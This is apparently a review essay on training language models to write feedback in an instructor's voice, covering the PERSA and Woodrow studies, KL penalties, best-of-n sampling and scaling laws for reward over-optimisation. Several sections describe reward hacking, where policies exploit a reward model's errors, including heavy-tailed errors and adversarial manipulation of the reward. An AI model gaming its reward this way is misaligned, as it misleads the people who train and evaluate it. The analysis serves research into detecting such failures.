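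BLEU ought to be the best evidence, because it uses the professor's own comments and doesn't involve the reward model. It counts how many runs of one to four words in a message also appear in the professor's comment. PERSA scored 95.8 out of 100 on Llama, which is hard to believe because it would require reproducing the professor's comments on unseen programs almost word for word. If the professor had written V and the model had produced the same 48 words with "plan" changed to "idea", the score would be about 95. Few instructors could match their own wording that closely if they wrote a comment twice.

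Very repetitive comments might explain such a score, but the team found that no test comment was more than 0.18 similar to any training comment, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO couldn't have supplied the missing words, since it gives the policy only a score for each message. The test comments may have reached the model in some other way, or the calculation may contain an error, but the paper lacks the detail needed to tell.

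Some figures are also inconsistent. The untrained Llama model's style score is 34.8 in the comparison of methods and 14.0 in the tests that left out parts of PERSA, on what should be the same data. BLEU after imitation is 80.0 in one table and 64.7 in the other. PPO on all parameters scored 92.0 for style in one set of tests, while the standard RLHF baseline scored 84.0 in the other. The researchers describe that baseline as optimised for general feedback quality, which may explain the last difference, but they don't explain the others. The gain over the untrained model is large with either baseline, at 61 or 82 points, but the small gaps between trained models are much less reliable.

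### What instructors and students thought of PERSA

Twelve instructors compared pairs of anonymous messages about the same program, one from PERSA and one from the untrained model. The percentages are consistent with a total of 55 judgements.

| Question | PERSA | Untrained model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 83.6% | 1.8% | 14.6% |
| Which is more helpful? | 85.5% | 1.8% | 12.7% |
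| Which sounds more like a human instructor? | 74.5% | 1.8% | 23.7% |
| Which has the more trustworthy tone? | 87.3% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Which is more technically correct? | 61.8% | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| Which gives away too much of the solution? | 27.3% | 27.3% | 45.4% |

On overall preference, 1.8% is a single judgement, so the instructors were nearly unanimous. Twenty students also rated five messages each from 1 to 5. Their ratings for clarity, helpfulness, trust and understanding of the problem averaged between 4.27 and 4.37. "It sounds like a real instructor" averaged 3.87, the lowest of the favourable statements, and the students' ratings varied widely.

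These surveys are good evidence that training improved the feedback, but the untrained model was a weak baseline. The instructors never compared PERSA with the imitation-trained model, which already had most of the gain in style, and they might have liked its messages just as much. In *Passing the Turing Test* (2025), 100 people tried to tell whether feedback came from a human instructor or a language model. They usually recognised the output of a model given only instructions in a prompt, but with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model their guesses were no better than chance. The study describes fine-tuning but no reward model, so imitation may be enough to make feedback sound human.

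Sounding human is also much easier than sounding like a particular professor. The participants in the PERSA surveys came from eight universities and could answer the questions without knowing how this professor writes. Ranjan and colleagues report no judgement by the professor, the one person who could have said whether the comments sounded right.

### Did PERSA over-optimise?

Ranjan and colleagues warn that a learned reward "remains vulnerable to misspecification or over-optimization even with KL regularization", and recommend monitoring and human oversight before anyone uses the system in a classroom. They could have tested for over-optimization by having the professor judge messages from several points in the PPO run, to see whether approval stopped rising while the reward continued to climb. They published results only for the finished models, with no graph of the reward against the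 professor's approval or any other independent measure.

The KL penalty seems to have done little by itself to keep the policy near its starting point, because the researchers set β to between 0.005 and 0.05. If V scores 1.10 more than P, as in the earlier example, the KL solution at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of V over P by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A policy trained all the way to that solution would write the highest-scoring message almost every time. The real scores may be on a smaller scale. Training also normally stops well before the solution, in which case how far the policy moved depends largely on how long PPO ran. The researchers don't report the final KL divergence.

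The sample message they show doesn't look exaggerated. It has one encouraging phrase, a diagnosis, a fix and three cases to rerun, which is much closer to V than to E. According to the instructors, PERSA also gave away too much of the solution no more often than the untrained model did. But one sample and 55 judgements can't rule out a slight drift in tone, especially since none of the judges knew the professor's normal tone.

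### A teaching team's choices during a live course

Woodrow and colleagues ran their system in two offerings of a probability course, the first with 330 students and 15 teaching assistants, the second with 289 students and 13 teaching assistants. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on assistants' past comments and used it for the first assignment. After each assignment, they trained the model again, using DPO on the assistants' latest choices. Each round used about 1,400 comparisons on average and took about seven hours on three GPUs.

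For each student's answer, an assistant saw one draft from the course's own model and another from GPT-4o. Sending a draft unchanged produced one comparison, while editing a draft or writing a new message produced two, one against each draft. GPT-4o also detected errors in a separate step.

The table shows whose text the assistants sent. It omits the fourth round, when a bug hid the equations in students' answers from both models.

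| Round | Training of the course model | Assistants' own text | Course model's draft | GPT-4o's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | DPO | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | DPO | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | DPO | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

When assistants sent a machine's draft, they picked the one from the course model 43% of the time in the first round and 52% to 67% of the time after the model had DPO training. Some of this apparent improvement could come from different assistants or easier questions, because a single assistant graded each problem and no problem appeared twice.

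In every round, the assistants wrote their own text for about half of the answers or more, and the share did not decline steadily. Each of these messages produced two comparisons. If all the choices went into training, between 66% and 83% of the comparisons set a message that an assistant had written or edited against a machine's draft, so the authorship confound was present in most of the data.

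Other teachers intervene much less. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analyses 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers reviewed. They accepted about 80% without changes. Around half of the teachers never edited anything, while about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of what they saw. The feedback that teachers edited tended to be longer than the rest, and they usually shortened it. If a grader never edits, developers can't tell whether she likes the drafts or is too busy to change them.

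Some systems, such as the one in *AICoFe Demo* by Becerra and colleagues (2026), expect the teacher to compose the final message from drafts. Three language models, all trained by imitation, each draft feedback from rubric scores and evaluators' comments. The program checks the drafts against limits the teacher has set, such as length and forbidden words, and generates a new draft if one fails. A teacher could use a length limit to stop a message like E without training a reward model.

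### The blind study

To compare the models under fairer conditions, Woodrow and colleagues recruited ten current or former course staff. Each compared 60 pairs of comments on students' answers to three problems, without knowing which model had written which comment. Every pair contained one comment from GPT-4o and one from either the imitation-trained model or the course model after several rounds of DPO.

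The evaluators preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. In the other 3.0% of cases, they considered neither fit to send. The DPO model's advantage is moderate, but impressive for a model that a department could run on its own machines.

They also rated how insightful each comment was, from 1 to 5. The DPO model averaged 3.13, the imitation-trained model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79. The first two started from the same language model and were used in the same course, so this is better evidence than anything in the PERSA surveys that training on comparisons can improve on imitation alone. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the DPO model had also learned from the assistants' own writing on several more assignments. All three models scored about the same for naturalness.

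Evaluators who chose the comments from Woodrow's DPO model often called them specific, encouraging and actionable. Those who chose GPT-4o's liked how concise they were and found the DPO model sometimes wordy or awkward. *Exploring Instructors' Views on Fine-Tuned Generative AI Feedback in Higher Education* also reports redundancy and suggestions long enough to overwhelm students. Outside education, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, warn that reward models that give a single score tend to produce wordy, superficially personalised text. Woodrow's system drew the same complaint about wordiness without using a reward model, which suggests that leaving one out doesn't prevent the problem.

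The training data in this study pooled the choices of more than ten assistants in each term, and the evaluators judged each comment by their own teaching preferences. A comment can suit most of the staff without sounding like any of them. The researchers also measured how similar the comments were to one another. Human graders' comments varied the most, GPT-4o's varied the least, and the DPO model's fell in between, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

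### More praise and fewer suggestions than the teachers

Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score comments from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The rubric came from *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, by Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), an early use of preference training for student feedback. Scarlatos's team had GPT-4 judge feedback on wrong answers to maths questions, then used its judgements to train another model with DPO. Their standard for good feedback was a rubric as GPT-4 applied it, whereas Woodrow's team took theirs from people who were actually marking.

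| Quality | Course model (DPO) | GPT-4o | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.932 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Suggests an improvement | 0.163 | 0.229 | 0.321 |
| Positive tone | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Overall | 0.724 | 0.664 | 0.682 |

The course model was more positive than the teachers and made suggestions about half as often. Both differences are many times larger than their margins of error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

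The tone scores are consistent with over-optimisation. The teachers' comments were slightly more positive than GPT-4o's, and the training data often marked a teacher's comment as better than a GPT-4o draft. A model that learned "more positive is better" from those pairs could become more positive than both the teachers and GPT-4o, much as a reward model trained only on V and P can come to favour E.

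The course model made fewer suggestions than GPT-4o, and exaggerating what the teachers preferred wouldn't explain this. Teachers made more suggestions than either model, so training on the comparisons that their own messages won should have led the course model to make more. Perhaps it made few to begin with and DPO did little to change that.

The comparison doesn't include a score for the imitation-trained model, though one would help to settle both questions. If that model already scored 0.989 for tone, DPO didn't change the tone score. The researchers also don't say whether the three sets of comments were about the same answers. Assistants may have written their own comments mostly for students who had made serious mistakes, which call for more suggestions and less praise.

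GPT-4o, the judge, may also have been unreliable. It rated the teachers' comments as correct less often than the course model's, perhaps because the teachers made mistakes or because it interpreted brief comments poorly. It found few suggestions in the DPO model's comments, yet the human evaluators praised that model for actionable suggestions. On a second rubric, though, GPT-4o was 8.7 times as likely to rate its own comments unhelpful as the DPO model's, so it wasn't simply favouring its own writing.

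A language model's feedback can also differ from teachers' feedback without any preference training. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) sorts comments on essays by type and compares each model's mix with that of teachers. Several models relied heavily on a single type, while the teachers spread their comments more evenly. LearnLM, which is fine-tuned for education, came closest to the teachers, and some of the larger general models were among the furthest away. A similar comparison before and after PPO would have been a useful check on PERSA, because such a comparison doesn't depend on the reward model.

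Even if the tone were shown to have changed, that wouldn't necessarily be drift, because teachers may not write everything they would approve of on reflection. A teaching assistant with two hundred answers to mark might leave out praise that she would be happy to see in a draft. The researchers could test this by showing assistants pairs of drafts that differ only in how positive they are, including some more positive than anything the assistants would write themselves.

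### Rewards for good tutoring in general

Much of the newer work on rewards for teaching is about what makes a good tutor, with no particular instructor in mind. *PEARL* (2026), for instance, trains tutors to guide students with questions. A judge model scores each complete session on accuracy, emotional support and several other qualities, and a session that ends too early can't earn a positive reward.

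In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) built a reward model for tutors' replies to mistakes in maths. They began by ranking replies that other researchers had labelled for eight qualities, using a weighted sum of those qualities. Locating the mistake had a weight of 1 and the tutor's tone 0.05, because they assumed tone mattered least.

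Four people with master's degrees in language technology or computer science then compared pairs of replies. Their choices didn't always follow the formula. In one case the formula ranked a reply that explained the order of operations higher, but they preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" because it made the student do the thinking. After discussion, the annotators agreed on a list of priorities that put factual accuracy first and didn't include tone.

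To get more training data, Petukhova and Kochmar had a language model rewrite replies so that one quality became better or worse. They trained their best reward model on the weighted ranking plus one group of these rewrites. It matched 74% of 414 human choices, compared with 64% for a general-purpose reward model 16 times its size. The 74% is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from several training mixtures tested on the same choices. The researchers haven't yet used the reward model to train a tutor.

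An earlier reward model by Jakub Macina and colleagues distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' 84% of the time. Petukhova and Kochmar point out that the novices often wrote generic comments such as "try again", which are easy to spot. Their own model scored 83% on a similar test, nine points more than on the human choices. A reward model for one grader could likewise seem better than it is if developers tested only whether it could tell her comments from generic machine text.

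Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers with other philosophies might rank the qualities differently. A general reward model of this kind could still be useful alongside a personal one, to check that a comment identifies the mistake and leaves the student something to work out. The grader's own comparisons could cover tone, which has little effect on the general model's scores.

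## Why more optimisation can move away from the grader

In the worked example, lowering β eventually moved the policy towards message E. Suppose the grader then reads E and dislikes it, so that her true values are 0 for P, 1.10 for V and −1 for E. The reward model scored them 0, 1.10 and 3.30, which is correct for the two messages she had compared but 4.30 points too high for E, which she had never seen.

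| Policy | Share of E | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | Encouraging sentences per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| β = 1.4 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 13% | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 2.46 | 2.45 | −0.30 | 2.23 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but the true value peaks when β is about 1.4. When β is below about 0.83, the policy serves her worse than the reference policy did, and when it is below about 0.58, she would be better off if every student got P.

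The last column can be misleading. At β = 1, the messages average 0.97 encouraging sentences and 3.04 test cases, almost exactly V's one and three. A developer who checked only those averages would approve, even though 29% of students get no encouragement and 13% get E.

Best-of-n also has a turning point. The true value of the chosen draft peaks at 0.93 with seven drafts, which are enough to get rid of nearly every P but rarely include an E. With 39 drafts, the value is back to that of a single draft, and from 74 onwards it is negative.

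### Selecting for luck

Some of a reward model's errors come from coincidences in its training data. A draft may score half a point too high because it contains a word that happened to appear in several messages the grader preferred. Developers who keep the highest-scoring of many drafts therefore select for these errors as well as for quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let X be a draft's true value and Z the error in its score, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then for each point that a draft scores above average, its expected true value is above average by

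Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance across drafts. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Say both are 1 and developers keep the best of 16 drafts. The winner scores about 2.5 points above average but is only about 1.25 points better, whereas a perfect reward model would have found a draft 1.77 points better. If the errors had a variance of 3, as they might after very few comparisons, the winner would be 0.88 points better.

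The fraction shrinks as the errors grow, but it never becomes negative. In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though not as high as the score itself. Luck makes optimisation less effective but doesn't make the feedback worse, so it can't explain the fall in the table.

### Leaving the range of the comparisons

As the score increases, the true value rises from P to V and then falls from V to E. The fall comes from a systematic error in how the reward model scores E. The model adds 1.10 points for each encouraging sentence, which is right for the first sentence but too much for the next two. It therefore overrates every message with three encouraging sentences, and further optimisation produces more of them.

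Gao and colleagues take their names for these effects from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who sorted the consequences of Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2018. Selecting for luck is *regressional* Goodhart, and leaving the range where the score was reliable is *extremal* Goodhart. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. The grader's longer comments may be better because they contain a fix, in which case padding makes a comment longer but no better. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a similar example. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the reward. Gao's team thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

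The division between harmless luck and harmful extrapolation holds only if the errors are independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where they aren't. If a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad messages but makes large errors on middling ones, too high as often as too low, strong enough selection will pick middling messages scored too high over good ones scored accurately. The mean true value then falls back to average.

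### When a few errors are enormous

The size of the largest errors also matters. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, so one message in a million gets a score more than 100 points too high. A policy could write messages like that 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its mean reward would rise by about a point or more, at a KL divergence of 0.08, less than a quarter of the figure for β = 1 in the table. With errors above 1,000, it could get about the same gain by writing such messages 0.1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.013. If the errors were normal with a variance of 1, using an error of 100 in 1% of messages would require a KL divergence of about 50.

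With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can collect unlimited proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and almost all of its messages are as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

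Experiments on two public reward models tested whether light or heavy tails are the case in practice. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for strings of tokens with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. The best string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. Both results point to light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors without proving it.

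If errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain why real reward models over-optimise. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true value, because the messages a reward model overrates most tend to have features that people dislike. E is one such message.

### The measured curve

To measure how true value changes during optimisation, researchers need many human judgements at every stage. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead replaced the human with a large reward model and defined its score as the true value. This *gold* model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter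 policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Both curves for the gold score have a simple form in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score is

R = d(a − b d),

and for PPO it is

R = d(a − b ln d).

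(The researchers write α and β for a and b.) The number a measures how much true improvement early optimisation brings, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks.

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a / 2b | a² / 4b | a / b |
| PPO | exp(a/b − 1) | b exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

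Since the KL divergence is d squared, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 drafts, and loses its whole gain at 16, or about 24 million drafts. The cost of generating drafts would normally stop anyone long before that. The P, V and E example turns bad much sooner because one draft in a hundred is already an E.

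The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They didn't test the PPO formula this way, and it can't be right near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

The decline can be uneven on a single question. When the policy was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the draft the proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top draft out of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. The top draft out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and the gold model's scores are themselves open to dispute.

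With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher, because b fell smoothly with size while a stayed about the same for PPO. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, and interpret its decline as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar outputs. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though they could not find a formula for the effect.

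Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it had less to gain, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same increase in proxy reward, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold score against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

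Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping training sooner. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The worked example behaves the same way, because β determines where on the curve the policy ends up but doesn't change the score the reward model gives E.

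### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Gao's team also found that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons does little better than guessing. Guessing gives a log loss of 0.693. In one of their tests, the average loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't improve the gold score.

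There are reasons to doubt that this threshold applies to a grader. If it did, a few hundred choices would be useless. The reward models behind the threshold started from GPT-3-era language models, some of them tiny, and had to learn what people like in requests of every kind. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that reward models generally start from extensively pretrained language models, and today's language models were trained on far more text than those of 2022. Such a model may already represent encouragement, hedging and test cases, so the grader's choices need only show how much she values each. Her reward model also has to cover only one kind of text, comments on student programs. A personalised design can learn its features from other instructors.

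Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger reward models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, which counts against the hope that better pretraining is the remedy. But they add that the result contradicted some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3, a recent family of language models. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts with up to 8,192 drafts. That peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained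 99.2% of the variation across ten training runs. Judging by the spacing of the runs, about three used 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so a flat stretch there should have made the formula fit poorly.

However, each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. The growth with M therefore reflects more varied prompts as well as more choices. A grader's few hundred choices would cover many more programs, which may help her. On the other hand, the gold model made all the choices. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit.

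Their theory also suggests how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In a simplified model, where the true values of messages are independent and normal, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible messages that would suit a given program, a rough measure of how far choices about one program carry over to another. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. With 300 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second is 1.9, so moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 2 brings no further benefit in this model and increases the risk of over-optimisation. With 3,000 comparisons the limit is about 4.1. Nobody knows p for an instructor's feedback, so these figures are illustrations, not recommended settings. Once the dataset is fairly large, the limit grows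 with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

### People, DPO and newer judges

The gold-model experiments leave out errors in human choices, and a gold model is more similar than a person is to the reward models trained on its labels. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier tested over-optimisation with human raters, using summarisation policies trained with a range of KL penalties. The raters at first liked the summaries better as the policy moved away from its starting point, but with further optimisation their approval fell behind what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Optimising against ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, also led to over-optimisation, so the problem isn't confined to learned rewards.

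Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods deteriorate at high KL divergences much as PPO does, often before one pass through the training data.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list features that policies exploit, including length, markdown formatting, emojis and particular short phrases. They attribute this exploitation to the reward model, which is trained on limited data and stays fixed, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

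The test closest to a question of voice uses fiction. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the winner. The model's choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller language models to imitate its choices and used them as judges during policy training. The policy generated two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy.

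A policy of 4 billion parameters, trained with a judge of the same size that reasoned before choosing, rose to a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap of 302 means the gold model would choose the earlier policy's story over the later one's about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge, which had not been trained on the gold model's choices, ended higher, at 542.

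Judges that answered without reasoning usually trained better policies, even though the reasoning judges had been more accurate on the original stories. Policies trained by the non-reasoning judges lost 60 points on average between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained by the reasoning judges. In one test, a judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. As in the experiments by Razin's group, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy.

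Under the reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked first, at about step 130 of 460, while the two smallest were still near their peaks at the end. This differs from the earlier result that policy size hardly affects over-optimisation, but there are too many differences between the methods to say why.

In these experiments, the researchers varied β in DPO between 0.1 and 0.002. The smallest value, which restrains the policy least, produced the highest gold rating, so more optimisation was apparently still improving the policies. No people rated the stories, and a check with a second language model did not confirm that the judges without reasoning were better.

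### How a voice could become a caricature

All of these experiments used pooled raters, votes or a gold model. Applying their results to a single instructor is an inference, but there is good reason to expect that her ratings would start to fall early in optimisation.

A few hundred choices leave large errors in the reward model and cover only a narrow range. The grader chooses between the policy's ordinary drafts, or between those drafts and her own comments, so each trait of her voice appears in amounts from none up to about her usual. Within that range, more of the trait usually wins. But she wants many of these traits only in moderation, such as one encouraging sentence, a few test cases and perhaps a little hedging, whereas more frequent correct diagnoses are always better. Optimisation that keeps improving the diagnosis can therefore push these traits past the amounts she wants.

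Suppose the amount of some trait varies normally across the reference policy's drafts, with standard deviation s, and the grader's ideal is g units above the average. The reward model gives w points for each extra unit. The KL solution then raises the average by ws²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Setting β to ws²/g brings the average exactly to the grader's ideal. Halving β from there doubles the shift, which puts the average as far above the ideal as it originally was below it.

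If her true value falls with the square of the distance from her ideal, the gain is proportional to 2gδ − δ², where δ is the shift. For a normal distribution, δ is proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence, so the gain has the form d(a − b d). A grader who wants a moderate amount of something and a reward model that has learned "more is better" are therefore enough to make the gain rise and then fall, even without noise. Gao and colleagues measured a curve of the same form for best-of-n, but this doesn't explain their result, which came from a gold model's preferences over general requests.

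A voice has many traits, but the same β applies to all of them. If ws²/g is twice as large for encouragement as for test cases, the β that gives the right number of test cases overshoots on encouragement by the full distance g. All else equal, the traits with the largest w overshoot first, and these are the ones that best predicted her choices. They are likely to be her most recognisable habits, so exaggerating them produces a caricature. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes over-optimisation in general as the combined effect of many smaller exploitations of particular features.

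Repetition could add to the effect. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect the repetition across the whole set. A grader's reward model has a similar limit because it scores each message by itself. "Searching for 1 and n separately was a good plan" is a pleasant opening for one comment, but students who read "was a good plan" in the first sentence every week will soon stop believing it.

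The argument could fail if the reward model has already learned from pretraining that praise becomes tiresome, because it may then score E below V without any help from the grader. It could also fail if the reference policy writes messages like E so rarely that optimisation seldom reaches them, but this gives less protection than it seems to. If E's share in the example were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, E would still overtake V once β fell below about 0.17, compared with 0.60 before. PERSA's β was below 0.17, though a short training run might end before E overtook V.

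The very positive tone of the model trained by Woodrow's team fits the argument, but the experiments with instructors don't settle whether more optimisation moves a model away from its grader, because neither team tracked one grader's approval during training. The proxy reward can't replace that measurement, because it rises both before and after the grader's approval peaks.

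## Telling whether the feedback still matches the grader

### Why the reward model can't check its own work

Developers who check whether training has helped by using the reward model to compare the policy's new messages with its old ones can miss damage caused by the reward model's own errors. In the example with P, V and E, the reward model would score every change from V to E as an improvement, and this same error is what draws the policy towards E. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't expose the error either, if those are also choices between messages like P and V.

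A second model is a better check only if its mistakes differ from the reward model's. Suppose, as in the earlier example of selecting for luck, that the drafts' true values and the reward model's errors both have a variance of 1, so half of each point gained is real. The second model's errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with the reward model's. For every point that selection adds to the reward model's score, the second model's score rises by an average of (1 + ρ)/2. If ρ is 0, that is half a point, which matches the true gain. If ρ is 0.8, it is 0.9 points, and scoring more drafts makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Independent errors average out over many drafts, so a grader who sometimes clicks on the wrong message can be a better check than a perfectly consistent model that shares the reward model's mistakes.

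A style classifier, like the one behind PERSA's style scores, can easily share them. It learns what distinguishes the grader's comments from other text, not how much of each trait she wants. Suppose each encouraging sentence multiplies the classifier's odds that she wrote the message by 4. Starting from even odds, it gives V an 80% chance of being hers and E a 98% chance. Like the reward model, the classifier was trained only on messages with little or no encouragement, and it extrapolates in the same direction.

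### Using people's own writing as the reference

Rezk and colleagues call it circular to evaluate a policy with the reward model that guided it. They measured how misleading the results can be by comparing several personalised methods, including PAL and VPL, on three datasets.

| Dataset | Material | People in training (comparisons each) | New people (comparisons each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries, with two opposing tastes | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) |
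| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | 1,232 (22) | 139 (15) |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 485 (49) | 126 (49) |

The researchers used reward-guided decoding because they considered training a policy for every user too expensive. This method combines the reward model's score with the language model's own score, so they measured accuracy in two ways. *Ranking accuracy* is how often the reward model alone scores the preferred text higher, and *policy accuracy* is how often the combined score does.

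On TLDR, a method called LoRE reached 83% ranking accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. A simple baseline with a small network for each user reached 78% ranking accuracy but only about 53% policy accuracy, which was worse than the 62% to 65% that the language models reached with no reward model. The researchers compared how the two accuracies ranked the methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. A tau of 0.08 means that the method with the better ranking accuracy also has the better policy accuracy in about 54% of pairs of methods, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. Only eight methods on each dataset had both figures, so these correlations are rough.

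Neither kind of accuracy shows what a language model will write. Rezk's group built Pref-LaMP to test that. In each comparison, the preferred text is a researcher's title for a paper, and the rejected text is someone else's title for a paper with a similar abstract. The group then generated titles with each method and compared them with the real ones using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. They also used each method's reward model to compare the generated titles with those the same language model wrote without guidance. The table shows some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter language model. GenARM is a reward model designed to score individual tokens.

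| Guidance | Ranking accuracy | Win rate by its own reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.5 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Researcher's titles for similar abstracts, in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

With four sizes of language model, GenARM and the pooled reward model won between 99.8% and 100% of comparisons when judged by their own scores. Yet at one of these sizes, GenARM's titles were slightly less like the real ones than unguided titles were, and the pooled model's were only half a point closer than unguided titles. LoRE's ranking accuracy was 19 points lower than the pooled model's, but its titles were just as close to the real ones. Retrieving the researcher's own titles for similar abstracts and putting them in the prompt beat every reward model by about three points. With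 a 0.5-billion-parameter model, however, the retrieved examples did slightly worse than no guidance, and the pooled reward model did about a point better.

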